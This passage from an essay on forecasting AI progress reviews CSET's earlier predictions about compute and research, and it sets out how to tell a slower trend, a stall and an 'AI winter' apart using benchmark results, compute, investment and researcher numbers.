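Its practical advice has a mixed record too. CSET told governments to put more effort into developing talented researchers and not to treat computing power as the main way to support them. Better methods did matter a great deal, but mostly alongside far more compute. CSET also suggested researchers might turn from brute force to specialised systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Instead, very large general-purpose models produced many of the biggest advances. CSET's concern that expensive compute would concentrate the field in a few research centres has held up much better.

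CSET's main mistake, like one of Moravec's in the 1970s, was misjudging how much people would spend on computers, which both understood less well than what computers could do. Moravec expected sponsors to pay for big machines, and they didn't. CSET doubted that anyone would keep paying, but several companies did. The financial news of 2026 is therefore more relevant to the next slowdown than the dates of the last two winters.

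### Telling a slower trend from a stall or a winter

| What to measure | Slower trend | Stall | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best results on tests that are still hard | Rise, but take longer to double | Level off at every leading laboratory | Could rise or level off |
| Compute for the largest training runs | Probably grows more slowly | Could still be growing fast | Stops growing or shrinks |
| Investment and research budgets | Can keep growing | Can keep growing for a year or more | Fall for several years |
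| Researchers and startups | Keep entering the field | Keep entering until money runs short | Leave, or stop calling their work AI |

A slower trend would show up fairly soon. If the doubling time of METR's time horizon rose from 3.6 months to 14, the best model's horizon would only double over the next 14 months, instead of growing about 15-fold. Telling that slower trend from a stall would take much longer. If each measurement can be off by a factor of two, a single doubling could be an error, so researchers would need more than two years of results to be confident.

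A score can stay flat while models are still improving, because they may have reached the top of the test or a laboratory may be holding back its best model. One weak release, like GPT-6.2, is also poor evidence about the whole field. Results from several laboratories on new tests, including tasks that a program can't check automatically, are better evidence of whether progress has stalled.

Croucher suggests looking for signs of a winter in companies' spending plans, their free cash flow and the extra interest that lenders charge them. That extra interest reacts first but gives many false alarms. Lower capital spending over several years would be much stronger evidence, especially if universities and governments also cut their research budgets.

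None of these measures identifies the cause of a stall. To find it, a laboratory could train models of several sizes with the same methods and enough good data for each. If the larger models still outperformed the smaller ones by the usual amount, more compute would still help, and a shortage of it could explain the stall. If they were hardly better on the tasks that matter, the field would be short of ideas, as McCarthy thought it was in 1976.
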